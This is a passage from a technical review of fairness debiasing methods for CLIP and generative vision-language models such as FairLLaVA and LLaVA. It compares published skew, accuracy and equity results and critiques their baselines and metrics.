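Berg and colleagues tested whether the effect carries over to other photographs by training on FairFace and measuring gender skew on UTKFace, a collection of about 20,000 faces. MaxSkew fell by 37%, from 0.034 to about 0.021, but NDKL rose by 17%, from 0.014 to about 0.016. Both changes are small in absolute terms because CLIP already had almost no gender skew on UTKFace. Training on UTKFace lowered MaxSkew on FairFace by only 8% and raised NDKL by 4%. The figures match those for the adversary-only version, so these tests appear to have used that version and don't show how well the more useful combined version transfers.

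Training against gender also reduced racial skew on FairFace, by 40% on MaxSkew and 45% on NDKL. This is a larger effect because racial MaxSkew started at 0.549. With seven racial groups and an even target, that score means one group took about 25% of the results instead of 14%. Debiasing reduced its share to about 20%.

In a separate test, CLIP labeled each face with one of 14 combinations of race and gender, one of four animals or one of three crime-related terms such as "thief". Gender debiasing lowered the share of crime-related labels from 26.9% to 14.9% for White faces, from 8.8% to 4.5% for Middle Eastern faces and from 3.0% to 1.7% for Black faces. The share of animal labels rose from 0.2% to 0.8% for both Black and White faces. The two tokens change every query, so part of this shift may be unrelated to gender.

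Kärkkäinen and Joo built the FairFace dataset from a public collection of Flickr photographs (*FairFace*, 2019). *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, gives the same origin and adds that crowd workers labelled race, gender and age with help from a model trained on their answers. Berg and colleagues mistakenly describe the faces as generated by a GAN, a type of neural network that produces synthetic images, and praise the dataset for protecting privacy. The mistake does not affect the skew figures, but the faces belong to real people, and the labels record how strangers perceived them.

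Hamidieh and colleagues audited the debiased model that Berg and colleagues had released and found a less encouraging result on race. They retrieved the top 100 FairFace images for each word on their list and measured how evenly the results were spread across groups. Of the four CLIP models they tested, the debiased one had the least gender bias and the most racial bias. The gap between men and women had narrowed mainly among White people. The original CLIP associated "ambitious" and "rich" most strongly with East Asian people, but the debiased model associated both words much more with White people. The debiased model also associated "terrorist" more strongly with Middle Eastern men, and less strongly with Middle Eastern women, than the original did.

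Hamidieh and colleagues compared a debiased model built on the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP with an original that used ViT-B/32, which divides an image into larger patches, so debiasing may not account for all of the difference. Berg and colleagues compared the same version with and without debiasing, which is a better test of its effect. But they used a narrower list of words and counted the top 1,000 results, which can hide skew in the top 100 that a user is more likely to see. The two results are compatible if gender debiasing reduces racial skew for some words and increases it for others.

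Computer vision researchers use the term "whac-a-mole" for when a model that loses one shortcut relies more on another. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) finds that this still happens when a method alters only the vectors of a frozen model, and that specifying which attribute to remove does not by itself solve the problem. Anyone who removes gender bias therefore also needs to measure bias by race and age, and preferably by combinations of these attributes.

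### A fixed classifier in place of the adversary

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, changed the image vectors instead of the query. They trained a classifier to predict race, gender and age from CLIP's image vectors, then froze it. Next, they trained a single linear layer that takes an image vector and produces a correction, or residual, to add to it. They trained this layer to keep the corrected vector close to the original, make the frozen classifier less confident, and make its predictions wrong.

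Seth and colleagues included the second aim, making the classifier unsure, because the third, making it wrong, did not work alone. When they only maximised the classifier's error, its predictions flipped from one group to another and remained confident. A confidently wrong classifier can still tell the groups apart, so one that is unsure about everyone is closer to the goal. In the final version, the weight on making the classifier wrong is one ten-thousandth of the weight on making it unsure.

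Freezing the classifier makes training easier, but the correction then only has to fool that one classifier. A newly trained one might still detect the information, as in the tests on text. Seth and colleagues' evidence that the information is gone consists mainly of plots in which the groups overlap and maps of which parts of an image CLIP responds to.

For negative captions on FairFace, the correction reduced CLIP's MaxSkew@1000 from 0.36 to 0.14 for gender and from 0.84 to 0.62 for race. Seth and colleagues also built PATA, a set of 4,934 photographs of people in 24 kinds of scene, such as a kitchen or a laboratory. They wrote captions to suit each scene, including "Photo of a homeless person" for people on benches. On PATA, skew in the first 100 results fell only from 0.25 to 0.23 for gender and from 0.69 to 0.64 for race. The correction was trained on cropped faces, and these results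 suggest that it loses much of its effect when the photograph shows the rest of the scene. The correction sometimes increased skew. For FLAVA, another model that matches images with text, racial skew on positive FairFace captions rose from 0.48 to 0.59.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 58.1% to 55.8%, and accuracy at recognising emotions in faces fell from 43.8% to 39.6%. Emotion accuracy may have fallen more because the correction removes information about faces. Removing all three attributes together reduced ImageNet accuracy much less than removing them one after another with separate corrections, which lowered it to 44.4%.

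Seth and colleagues also tried training the classifier and the correction together, as Berg and colleagues had done with their adversary and tokens. The training did not converge, even with other settings, and skew was much worse. Joint training can therefore fail on image vectors, but this experiment did not test Berg and colleagues' tokens. DeAR may also be fragile. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024), which proposes a competing method called SFID, finds that DeAR is sensitive to its training settings.

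### Debiasing images and text together

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, argue that earlier methods damage CLIP because they treat images and text unequally. A matching score depends on both the image vector and the text vector, so changing only one can lower the score of an image and its correct caption. Deleting the same dimensions from both, as CLIP-clip does, does not solve the problem if the two have different biases. In their tests, CLIP's image vectors linked men with careers and women with family, while the significant biases in its text vectors were about race and about gender and science.

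The method trains a small module that estimates the part of each image or text vector that expresses the sensitive attribute, then subtracts it. It does not use an adversary. The first of its two training losses makes the estimates for an image and its caption agree. The second uses pairs of captions that differ in one word, such as "male" and "female", and trains the module so that the debiased version of either caption matches images about as well as the original caption did.

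On FairFace, this lowered gender MaxSkew from 0.218 to 0.080 and racial MaxSkew from 0.528 to 0.353 for the same version of CLIP that Berg and colleagues used. Age MaxSkew fell less, from 0.657 to 0.608. ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 0.3 points. Results with other photographs were mixed. On FACET, which shows whole bodies, gender MaxSkew fell only from 0.478 to 0.446. In the worst case, training a larger CLIP on UTKFace raised its racial MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.538 to 0.761.

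The FACET result is hard to interpret because the target ignores the mix of people in the collection. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli's *Supplementary Materials for Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* sets the target at an equal share for each group. About 76% of the people in PATA, for example, are younger adults, so a random ranking of its photographs would have an age MaxSkew of ln(0.76/0.5) = 0.42 against an equal target. Seth and colleagues compare results with the collection's own mix, so the same ranking would have no skew by their measure. Some of the skew that remains on FACET may therefore come from the mix of people in its photographs.

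The researchers introduced ABLE, the harmonic mean of ImageNet accuracy and e^(−MaxSkew), to combine utility and fairness in one number. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) still reports it alongside MaxSkew and NDKL. ImageNet mostly tests object recognition, so a method could make CLIP worse at reading facial expressions, as DeAR did, without a large effect on the ABLE score.

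Tests that remove one part of the method at a time only partly support the argument about unequal treatment. Without the loss that makes image and text estimates agree, gender MaxSkew was 0.095 instead of 0.080, and ImageNet accuracy was only 0.2 points lower. The loss mattered more for race, where MaxSkew was 0.492 without it and 0.353 with it. In *Freeze and Reveal*, a 2025 study, debiasing CLIP's image encoder alone completely closed the gender gap on one test, but in another model, PaliGemma 2, the text side was the main source of bias. Whether a method has to change both sides may depend on the model, the attribute and the test.

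Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli compared their method with CLIP-clip and with Biased-prompts, which alters only text vectors, but not with any adversarial method. They reduced gender MaxSkew by 63%, while Berg and colleagues reduced it by 52% with the contrastive loss, but the two teams used different test images, so the difference is weak evidence that one method is better.

### A formula instead of training

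*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no training or labelled faces. For a query such as "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes several phrasings about a male doctor and several about a female doctor. CLIP converts each phrasing to a vector, and the method averages the vectors for each gender. The difference between the two averages is the gender direction for that query. The method then shrinks the part of each text and image vector that lies along this direction and rescales the vector back to length 1.

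Removing the gender component completely would make the vector equally similar to the male and female versions, but would also move it furthest from its original meaning. Lian and colleagues derive a formula for a compromise in which the remaining gender component and the change in the vector are the same fraction of their largest possible values.

Suppose a vector has a component of 0.28 along the gender direction and 0.96 in all other directions. Removing the gender component entirely would leave the vector with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. The formula shrinks the gender component to 0.11 and keeps a similarity of about 0.985, so both quantities are at 39% of their maximum.

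The "utility guarantee" limits how much the matching score between an image and a text can change. If both vectors are like the one in the example, the limit is about 0.35. This is loose, because cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and much smaller changes can reorder a ranking. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee applies to the geometry of the vectors and not to performance on any task, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

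One experiment used a larger version of CLIP to classify whether celebrities had blond hair. In the hair category with the larger gap, the original model's true positive rates differed by an average of 45.0 points between groups defined by gender and age. The new method reduced this gap to 40.1 points and slightly improved accuracy. No tested method reduced the gap below 40 points, so removing a gender direction leaves most of it in place.

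They included Berg and colleagues' tokens in the retrieval comparison. They used two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30K and COCO, to measure skew and utility on the same images. They measured skew by gender on Flickr30K and by combinations of gender and skin tone on COCO. The retrieval score is again the share of captions for which the right image is among the first five results.

| Method | Flickr30K MaxSkew | Flickr30K retrieval | COCO MaxSkew | COCO retrieval |
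|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.203 | 91.0% | 0.134 | 83.8% |
| Berg and colleagues' tokens | 0.129 | 87.2% | 0.128 | 77.2% |
| CLIP-clip | 0.117 | 87.7% | 0.099 | 76.1% |
| Closed-form method | 0.118 | 90.4% | 0.101 | 81.1% |

The adversarial tokens reduced gender skew on Flickr30K by 36%, less than the 52% in the original experiment. On COCO they hardly reduced skew, yet retrieval fell by 6.6 points. The closed-form method did better than the tokens on all four measures. CLIP-clip had the lowest skew on both collections, but it lowered retrieval about as much as the tokens did. In *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating*, however, CLIP-clip raised racial MaxSkew from 0.698 to 0.840 for one version of CLIP.

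Lian and colleagues attribute the tokens' poor results to training on cropped faces, which would also fit DeAR's small effect on PATA, though they did not run DeAR itself. In their experiments, applying the formula to images alone or to text alone lowered Flickr30K skew from 0.203 to about 0.134. This drop was four-fifths of the reduction from applying it to both.

It is unclear why Flickr retrieval rose by 2.6 points with the tokens in Berg and colleagues' experiment but fell by 3.8 points in Lian and colleagues' experiment. The two teams used different versions of CLIP. The result may also depend on how Lian and colleagues trained the tokens, since Berg and colleagues' gain came from the contrastive loss on Flickr captions.

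## Experiments on models that write answers and reports

A generative VLM, unlike a matching model, uses a language model to turn image vectors into text. The language model may pick up traces of gender or race that debiasing left behind, or rely on its own associations. Removing demographic information from its hidden states, the vectors passed between its layers, could therefore change what it writes a lot or hardly at all.

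Few researchers seem to have tried adversarial debiasing on generative VLMs. Even in medicine, where interest in fairness is high, the obvious example, *AdFair-CLIP* (2025), is a matching model. It joins the vector of a chest X-ray to the vector of its written report and trains an adversary to predict the patient's group from the pair. The main evidence on a generative VLM comes from *FairLLaVA*, in which Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) built an adversarial baseline to compare with their own method.

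### FairLLaVA and its adversarial baseline

FairLLaVA writes the findings section of a radiology report from a chest X-ray. Bhosale and colleagues measure whether the reports are equally good for all demographic groups. Counting stereotyped words would reveal little, since these reports seldom mention gender or race. The researchers suspect that models use demographic cues as shortcuts, because earlier research found that a classifier can predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray.

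Their method adds a small classifier, φ, that predicts a patient's age group, race and gender from the hidden state h in the language model's 16th layer. Each training step first updates the classifier, using the loss

classifier loss = − average of ln φ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the group of patient i, and φ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct group. The step then holds the classifier fixed and updates the report writer, which has to match the radiologist's words while also reducing a second loss:

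information loss = average of ln φ(aᵢ | hᵢ) − average of ln φ(aᵢ | hⱼ), where i and j are different patients

This loss estimates mutual information, a measure of how much the hidden state reveals about the group. Suppose a batch contains one woman and one man, and the classifier gives each a 90% probability of being the correct gender. The first average is ln 0.9 = −0.11. The second average uses the probabilities the classifier assigns to "woman" for the man's hidden state and "man" for the woman's. Both are 10%, so the average is ln 0.1 = −2.30. The loss is the difference, 2.20. If the classifier gives 50% for everyone, the loss is zero.

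The estimate is an upper bound on the true mutual information only if the classifier's probabilities are right, so a weak classifier can miss information here too. The loss can also fall below zero. If the report writer made the classifier assign 90% probability to the wrong gender, the loss would be −2.20. This rewards the report writer for making the classifier confidently wrong, the same incentive that caused problems for DeAR. Updating the classifier at every step limits this, because the classifier can then learn the reversed pattern.

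FairLLaVA's classifier therefore works as an adversary, although Bhosale and colleagues do not call it one. The baseline they do call adversarial differs mainly in using a classifier that they trained beforehand, as in DeAR. They trained it for three epochs (passes through the data) on the hidden states of LLaVA-Rad, a radiology version of LLaVA, until it predicted patients' groups with 72% accuracy. They then used it to debias three middle layers for one epoch. They do not state the baseline's loss, which makes its results harder to interpret.

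### Combining quality and equality in one score

Bhosale and colleagues summarise each model with an equity-scaled score:

equity-scaled score = M / (1 + ΔM)

M is the model's overall quality, and ΔM is the gap in quality between the groups with the best and worst reports. One of the quality measures is GREEN, which uses a language model to check a report for clinically significant errors. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. LLaVA-Rad has an overall GREEN of 35.8 and a racial gap of 8.0, so its score is 35.8 / (1 + 8.0) = 4.0.

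Dividing quality by the gap only partly penalises levelling down. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, has an overall GREEN of 16.1 and a racial gap of 1.9, which gives it a score of 5.6. This is higher than LLaVA-Rad's score, even though Qwen2.5-7B's GREEN is less than half of LLaVA-Rad's. Bhosale and colleagues acknowledge cases like this and call them an artifact of the trade-off.

The choice of units is part of the problem. GREEN is measured out of 100, so a gap of a few points outweighs the 1 in the denominator. If GREEN ran from 0 to 1, LLaVA-Rad would score 0.33 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.16, reversing their order. The overall scores and the gaps are more informative when read separately.

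### Results on chest X-rays

The main experiment used MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays and reports with about 400,000 training images. The table gives the overall GREEN score and the gaps between groups. It includes resampling, which shows the model more examples from small groups, and reweighting, which makes errors on small groups count more in training.

| Model | Overall GREEN | Racial gap | Age gap | Gender gap |
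|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad, not debiased | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 |
| FairLLaVA | 34.3 | 10.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| Adversarial baseline | 9.4 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 0.3 |
| Resampling | 34.6 | 15.3 | 16.1 | 1.2 |
| Reweighting | 24.4 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 0.0 |

The adversarial baseline has smaller gaps than LLaVA-Rad for all three attributes, but it lost almost three-quarters of the report quality. Its small gaps for race and gender partly reflect reports that were poor for everyone. Its age gap is still large, at 11.3 points, which is more than its overall score.

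FairLLaVA kept nearly all of LLaVA-Rad's quality and narrowed the gaps for age and gender, but its racial gap on GREEN was 2 points larger. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the findings and body parts in the generated report match those in the reference report. On that measure, the racial gap fell from 6.2 to 3.5 points and the age gap from 20.0 to 5.6, while overall quality fell from 29.8 to 28.5.

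The groups also differ in their mix of ages and genders. When Bhosale and colleagues compared races only within the same age group and gender, the racial gap on GREEN was 4.8 points for FairLLaVA and 6.3 for LLaVA-Rad. They also matched patients from different groups whose X-rays looked alike and showed the same conditions. The racial gap between matched patients halved on RadGraph-F1, from 13.7 to 6.7, but hardly changed on GREEN, from 24.5 to 23.1, so whether FairLLaVA reduced racial bias depends on the measure.

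It may also depend on chance. Bhosale and colleagues report wide confidence intervals and note that the gap between the best and worst groups is especially noisy when some groups are small. One test-set analysis included 1,381 reports from White patients but only 77 from Asian patients and 51 from Hispanic patients. The choice of layer may also make the method look better than it is. They compared several options on MIMIC-CXR, and the figures for the one they chose are almost identical to the final results, which suggests that they chose it using the test data.

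Small groups can also make a real gap hard to detect. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found no statistically significant differences by gender, age or race for another X-ray model and concluded that its performance was equitable. But the model's average score was 1.13 for White women and 0.92 for non-White women. A test that cannot distinguish a difference that large from chance is weak evidence that the model treats the groups equally.

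Another risk is that a model closes its gaps by writing blander reports. *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say* (Parikh, Feragen and colleagues, 2026) shows that repetitive reports that omit clinical terms can still score well on overlap with a radiologist's wording. Bhosale and colleagues checked whether FairLLaVA still reported diseases about as often as radiologists did, and found that it mostly did. For patients aged 65 and over, for example, 82% of its reports mentioned fluid around the lungs, against 76% of the radiologists' reports. However, they checked only findings present in at least 70% of a group's reports, so the result is weak evidence about rarer conditions, which a bland report is more likely to omit.

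On PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, FairLLaVA changed very little. Overall GREEN was 40.0, against 39.8 for LLaVA-Rad, and the age gap fell only from 31.5 points to 30.5. Demographic shortcuts may not cause most of that gap, or the method may have failed to remove them. Bhosale and colleagues do not report how well a new classifier can predict age, race or gender from FairLLaVA's hidden states, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

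### Why the adversarial baseline collapsed

Bhosale and colleagues argue that a frozen classifier, trained in isolation, pushes the report-writing model to discard everything related to a patient's age, including medically useful signs, and to lose much of what it had learned about disease. They say that training the classifier alongside the model gives the model time to separate age from those signs.

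They tested this with two versions of FairLLaVA that debiased only for age. One used a classifier that they had trained for three epochs and then frozen, and the other trained the classifier jointly.

| Version | Overall GREEN | Overall RadGraph-F1 | Equity-scaled GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier | 33.1 | 27.2 | 2.1 |
| Jointly trained classifier | 34.1 | 28.5 | 2.4 |

Joint training was better on every reported measure, which gives the explanation some support. But freezing the classifier lowered GREEN by only about 1 point, so freezing alone does not explain why the adversarial baseline lost more than 26.

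Both versions in this test kept FairLLaVA's information loss and dealt with one attribute. The baseline removed three attributes at once, altered three layers, and may also have used a different loss. Any of these differences, or a poorly chosen weight on the adversary, could have caused most of the damage. Bhosale and colleagues write that this kind of method can cause forgetting if its settings are not tuned carefully, but they do not describe searching for better settings.

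The FairLLaVA researchers also had no strong incentive to make the baseline work, since it competes with their own method. This problem is common with baselines and doesn't imply bad faith. Still, one implementation, adapted from a method for CLIP, is not enough to show that adversarial debiasing fails on generative VLMs. The results for FairLLaVA itself are more encouraging, because it uses much the same min-max training and the model kept its quality.

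### Removing gender or averaging over it

*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests removal more directly. One of its baselines, GenProj, finds the directions in the image vectors that separate men from women and deletes the vectors' components along them. The language model then uses the altered vectors to answer questions about the image.

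The questions come from GenderBias-VL, a set of artificial pictures of people at work in which each person appears as a man and as a woman. The model chooses between two occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary. Bias is the average change, in percentage points, in the probability of an answer when only the gender changes, calculated over the ten most biased pairs of occupations. The table also includes CED, which is Xiao and colleagues' own method, and a method that asks the model to explain possible biases in the options before it answers.

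| Method | LLaVA-1.5 bias | LLaVA-1.5 accuracy | Qwen3-VL bias | Qwen3-VL accuracy | InternVL2 bias | InternVL2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.2 | 68.5% | 15.7 | 77.7% | 16.2 | 76.1% |
| GenProj | 22.4 | 68.7% | 15.5 | 76.7% | 16.0 | 75.9% |
| Explaining biases first | 13.6 | 62.1% | 7.4 | 69.9% | 14.2 | 75.7% |
| CED | 7.9 | 68.9% | 4.1 | 76.0% | 9.1 | 78.8% |

Deleting the gender directions reduced bias by less than 4% in all three models, most likely because the language model can still distinguish men from women. Deleting a few directions removes only what a simple linear classifier would find. GenProj had more effect on positive sentiment in free text. When LLaVA-1.5 described photographs of people in seven occupations, the difference in positive sentiment between men and women fell from 1.7% to 1.0%, although the difference in stereotyped words rose slightly.

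CED keeps the gender information in the image and averages predictions across genders. It uses 1,000 photographs each of men and women to find a direction in the image vectors that separates the two, then shifts the image along that direction to simulate a person of the other gender. The language model processes both versions. For each word, CED finds the layer where the two sets of predictions differ most and combines them there. If the original image makes "lawyer" more likely and the shifted one makes "secretary" more likely, the combined prediction falls in between. CED gives more weight to confident predictions, but changing the strength of this weighting made almost no difference, so it works much like a plain average.

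This reduced bias by 44% to 74%, with little change in accuracy. On MMBench, a test of general ability, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 lost less than half a point, and Qwen3-VL lost 2.3 points. LLaVA-1.5 took 7.8 seconds instead of 5.5 to write a passage of about a hundred words. In the free descriptions, the difference in stereotyped words fell by 44% for LLaVA-1.5.

The comparison favours CED somewhat, because Xiao and colleagues used a tenth of each benchmark to choose how far CED shifts the image, while the rival methods kept their original settings. Averaging can also make a correct answer less likely. In one example, the original model gave the right answer, "legal secretary", a probability of 94% for one version of a picture and 77% for the version with the other gender. CED changed these to 76% and 82%, which narrowed the gap and reversed its direction but made the right answer much less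 likely for the first version.

### Editing hidden states and neurons

Other methods alter the VLM's hidden states while it runs, without retraining it. Their results look good partly because each uses a measure of bias that suits it.

*Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time via Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering* (2024) steers hidden states away from a sensitive attribute so that the model writes less about it. In tests on LLaVA and a model family based on Llama 3, this reduced text about people's perceived race, gender, age and appearance without lowering accuracy. That reduction is weak evidence of fairness on its own, because a description that never mentions gender can still be more flattering about men. However, the method also made the sentiment of the text more equal across groups.

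Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"*, asked models questions such as which gender is likely to do a better job in a given occupation, and counted answers like "both" or "equal" as fair. They sorted the models' hidden states by whether the resulting answer was fair, averaged each group, and edited new hidden states to remove the biased average and strengthen the fair one. The share of fair answers about gender rose from 55% to 68% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 75% to 86% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Accuracy on a general test of questions about images fell by at most 0.3 points.

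This may teach the model little more than to say "equal". When the weights were set badly, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered "Fair fair." It is also unclear whether the edited model would treat a particular woman's photograph differently, because the test asks for opinions about society and tells the model not to treat the picture as strong evidence.

In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) try to find the parts of the image encoder that represent each group. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, so that each number tends to stand for one recognisable feature. They look for numbers, which they call neurons, that respond to the faces of one group but not to others. They set these neurons to zero and convert the list back into an image vector. The model then uses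 a mixture of the edited vector and the original.

For LLaVA-1.5, bias was the share of questions about skills, occupations and traits that the model answered yes to significantly more often for one gender. General ability was its score on the MME benchmark.

| Share of edited vector | Questions with a gender difference | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 1,440 |
| 60% | 50% | 1,454 |
| 80% | 48% | 1,360 |
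| 100% | 41% | 1,152 |

A moderate edit reduced bias without reducing the model's ability, but a stronger edit did reduce it. An and colleagues also tested InternVL2 on questions that could not be answered from the image, where the correct response was to say so. Its accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.7% on questions about gender and from 43.1% to 47.5% on questions about age. These gains are modest, and this is one of the few results here on unsupported claims about people.

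The "social neurons" that the method switches off may matter less than their name implies. An and colleagues ran a control experiment on CLIP, in which switching off randomly chosen neurons reduced gender skew in image searches almost exactly as much as switching off the gender neurons. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from passing the vectors through the autoencoder, which loses some information whichever neurons are off. For age and race, switching off the chosen neurons reduced skew clearly more than switching off random ones. It is uncertain whether these results also apply to LLaVA.

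### Training on counterfactual pictures

Developers with the resources to retrain a model can change its training data. In *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (2025), Cheng, Guo and colleagues used an image generator to make about 60,000 pictures for 18 concepts, such as "good student" and "weapon user". For each concept, the pictures show men and women of different races and ages. Fine-tuning on them teaches a model that the concept does not depend on the person's group.

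Cheng and colleagues go further by giving more weight to cases that run against the model's stereotypes. They calculate skew with the same formula as for image rankings, but among the people the model gives a label to, and multiply each picture's training loss by e^(−skew). Suppose that half of the good students in the data are women, but women are 75% of the people the model calls good students. The skew is then 0.41 for women and −0.69 for men. If these are the largest skews for those pictures, a picture of a female good student gets a weight of 0.67 and a picture of a male one gets a weight of 2. The method would also show the model more pictures of male good students.

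The table gives the maximum skew on FairFace, averaged over concepts, and accuracy on MMBench.

| Version | LLaVA-7B skew | LLaVA-7B accuracy | Qwen-VL-7B skew | Qwen-VL-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 64.7% | 0.85 | 74.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the pictures | 0.49 | 63.9% | 0.69 | 74.8% |
| Cheng and colleagues' full method | 0.40 | 64.2% | 0.26 | 75.6% |

LLaVA got most of its improvement from balanced pictures alone, while Qwen-VL gained much more from the extra weighting. Neither model lost much accuracy. But the test question begins "Based on the race, gender, and age of the face" and requires the model to pick a label such as "pleasant" or "unpleasant". A lower skew means that the model still guesses, but more evenly across groups.

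In *Beyond Attribute-Centric Fairness*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) later tested the method on Janus-Pro, a model that can write text, describe pictures and create them. On Cheng and colleagues' pictures, the method reduced the average size of the skew from 0.22 to 0.02 for gender and from 0.25 to 0.03 for race, but only from 0.40 to 0.34 for age. The model's written answers to text prompts still differed between men and women as much as before, and the people in the pictures it created were slightly less balanced by gender.

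Lin and colleagues designed an alternative, OmniDebias, to remove stereotypes while keeping the model's knowledge of gender. They reason that the change in hidden states from a male to a female CEO should equal the change from a male to a female nurse. They treat the average change as legitimate knowledge and departures from it as bias, pool these departures across attributes and tasks, and train the model to suppress them. On the same pictures, OmniDebias reduced skew to 0.14 for gender, 0.19 for race and 0.21 for age. Cheng and colleagues' method reduced it more for gender and race, but less for age. OmniDebias also improved the balance of genders in the pictures the model created, from 0.25 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect balance.

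## Standardised comparisons with ordinary, well-tuned training

In most experiments so far, the researchers who proposed a method also trained or chose the ordinary model it was compared with. This can unintentionally favour the new method, because results depend on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. If researchers tune these settings for their own method but train the baseline with standard ones, the reported improvement combines the effects of debiasing and better settings.

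Training settings alone can change the conclusion of a comparison. Tan and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers to recognise wavy hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The gap in accuracy between men and women was 7.89 percentage points with the Adam optimizer and 6.76 points with SGD. LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, had a gap of 6.93 points. LAFTR therefore seems to reduce bias if the baseline uses Adam, but to increase it slightly if the baseline uses SGD.

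### A benchmark that tunes every method

Tan and colleagues built the NH-Fair benchmark to compare methods on equal terms. They tested ordinary training and 13 alternatives on seven datasets, searching 100 to 200 settings for each combination of method and dataset. The experiments took over 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

CelebA, UTKFace, FairFace and FACET contain photographs of people. HAM10000 and Fitz17k contain images of skin conditions, which the model classifies as benign or malignant. Their groups are younger and older patients, or patients with lighter and darker skin. Waterbirds contains images of birds against land or water and has no demographic groups.

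"NH" stands for "no harm", the rule that no group may do worse than under ordinary training. For a strong baseline, Tan and colleagues chose the ordinarily trained model whose accuracy on each group came closest to the best that any such model had reached for that group. They then looked for settings of each debiasing method that improved results for both groups on validation data. If they found none, they looked for settings that helped the worse-off group at the expense of the other. They checked the chosen models on separate test data.

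On the test data, LAFTR improved performance for both groups on three datasets (UTKFace, FACET and Fitz17k), reduced it for both on HAM10000, and widened the disparity on the other three. The table compares LAFTR with ordinary training and with RandAugment, which applies random changes, such as rotations and shifts, to the training images. Results are accuracy for CelebA and AUC for the medical datasets. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random malignant case higher than a random benign one, so 50% is chance.

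| Dataset | Method | Overall | Worse-off group | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 86.57% | 83.76% | 6.76 points |
| CelebA | LAFTR | 86.55% | 83.67% | 6.93 points |
| CelebA | RandAugment | 86.72% | 83.89% | 6.80 points |
| HAM10000 | Ordinary training | 88.35% | 84.67% | 4.11 points |
| HAM10000 | LAFTR | 86.71% | 81.68% | 6.18 points |
| HAM10000 | RandAugment | 89.09% | 84.67% | 4.99 points |
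| Fitz17k | Ordinary training | 89.74% | 88.39% | 2.92 points |
| Fitz17k | LAFTR | 90.95% | 89.67% | 2.87 points |
| Fitz17k | RandAugment | 91.29% | 90.15% | 2.51 points |

Counting datasets makes some of these differences look more important than they are. On CelebA, LAFTR had essentially no effect. It widened the gap by 0.17 points, which is half the standard deviation of the gap across five runs of ordinary training (0.34 points).

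On HAM10000, the adversary worked as Madras and colleagues intended, reducing the difference between younger and older patients in how often the model predicted a malignant condition from about 18 points to 9. But skin cancer is more common in older people, so an accurate model should not satisfy demographic parity. AUC fell for both groups. The worse-off group lost 3 points, although its result also varied by about 2 points between runs of ordinary training.

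The opposite happened on Fitz17k, where LAFTR raised the AUC for both groups by more than a point, but the demographic parity gap did not change and the equalized-odds gap grew slightly. The improvement therefore probably did not come from hiding skin tone. An ordinary model trained with a third optimizer, AdamW, did better than LAFTR, with an AUC of 90.45% for the worse-off group and a gap of 2.11 points. That comparison favours ordinary training, since Tan and colleagues did not try AdamW with LAFTR.

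LAFTR's best result was on FACET, where the task was to say whether a face was visible. Accuracy rose from 67.6% with ordinary training to 70.7%, the highest of any method, and the worse-off group gained more than 4 points. But a model that always answered "no" would be right about 67% of the time, so ordinary training had learned very little. LAFTR took about 46% longer to run, averaged over four datasets.

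### What simple augmentation achieves

RandAugment met the no-harm rule on all seven datasets. It requires no group labels and was not designed for fairness. Tan and colleagues left out colour changes because these could alter a person's apparent skin tone.

With RandAugment, the accuracy gap between groups grew on five of the seven datasets, although the paper describes augmentation as a consistent way to improve parity. On HAM10000, for example, the worse-off group's AUC stayed the same while the other group's improved. RandAugment reduced demographic parity gaps on five datasets, but mostly by less than a point. These results are better evidence that careful training can help everyone than that it makes a model treat groups equally.

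The benchmark also chooses models by each group's accuracy or AUC, whereas LAFTR targets demographic parity or equalized odds. Methods that focus on those targets can reach them. GapReg adds the gap between groups to the training loss, which is equivalent to an optimal output-only adversary. On CelebA, GapReg cut the equalized-odds gap from 18 points to 6 and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. But it harmed both groups on five of the seven datasets, so whether it beats ordinary training depends on how much accuracy a developer would give up for parity.

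A method may not work on new images even after a careful search for settings. LAFTR's result (such as "improved both groups" or "harmed both") fell in the same category on validation and test data for only three of the seven datasets. DFR, which retrains only a model's final layer, improved both groups on all seven validation sets but on only two of the test sets. A paper that reports results only on the data used to choose its settings could therefore make a method look much more reliable than it is.

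These results come from ResNet-18, a small image classifier, not a VLM. They weaken the general case for adversarial debiasing, but a model that also uses language might respond differently.
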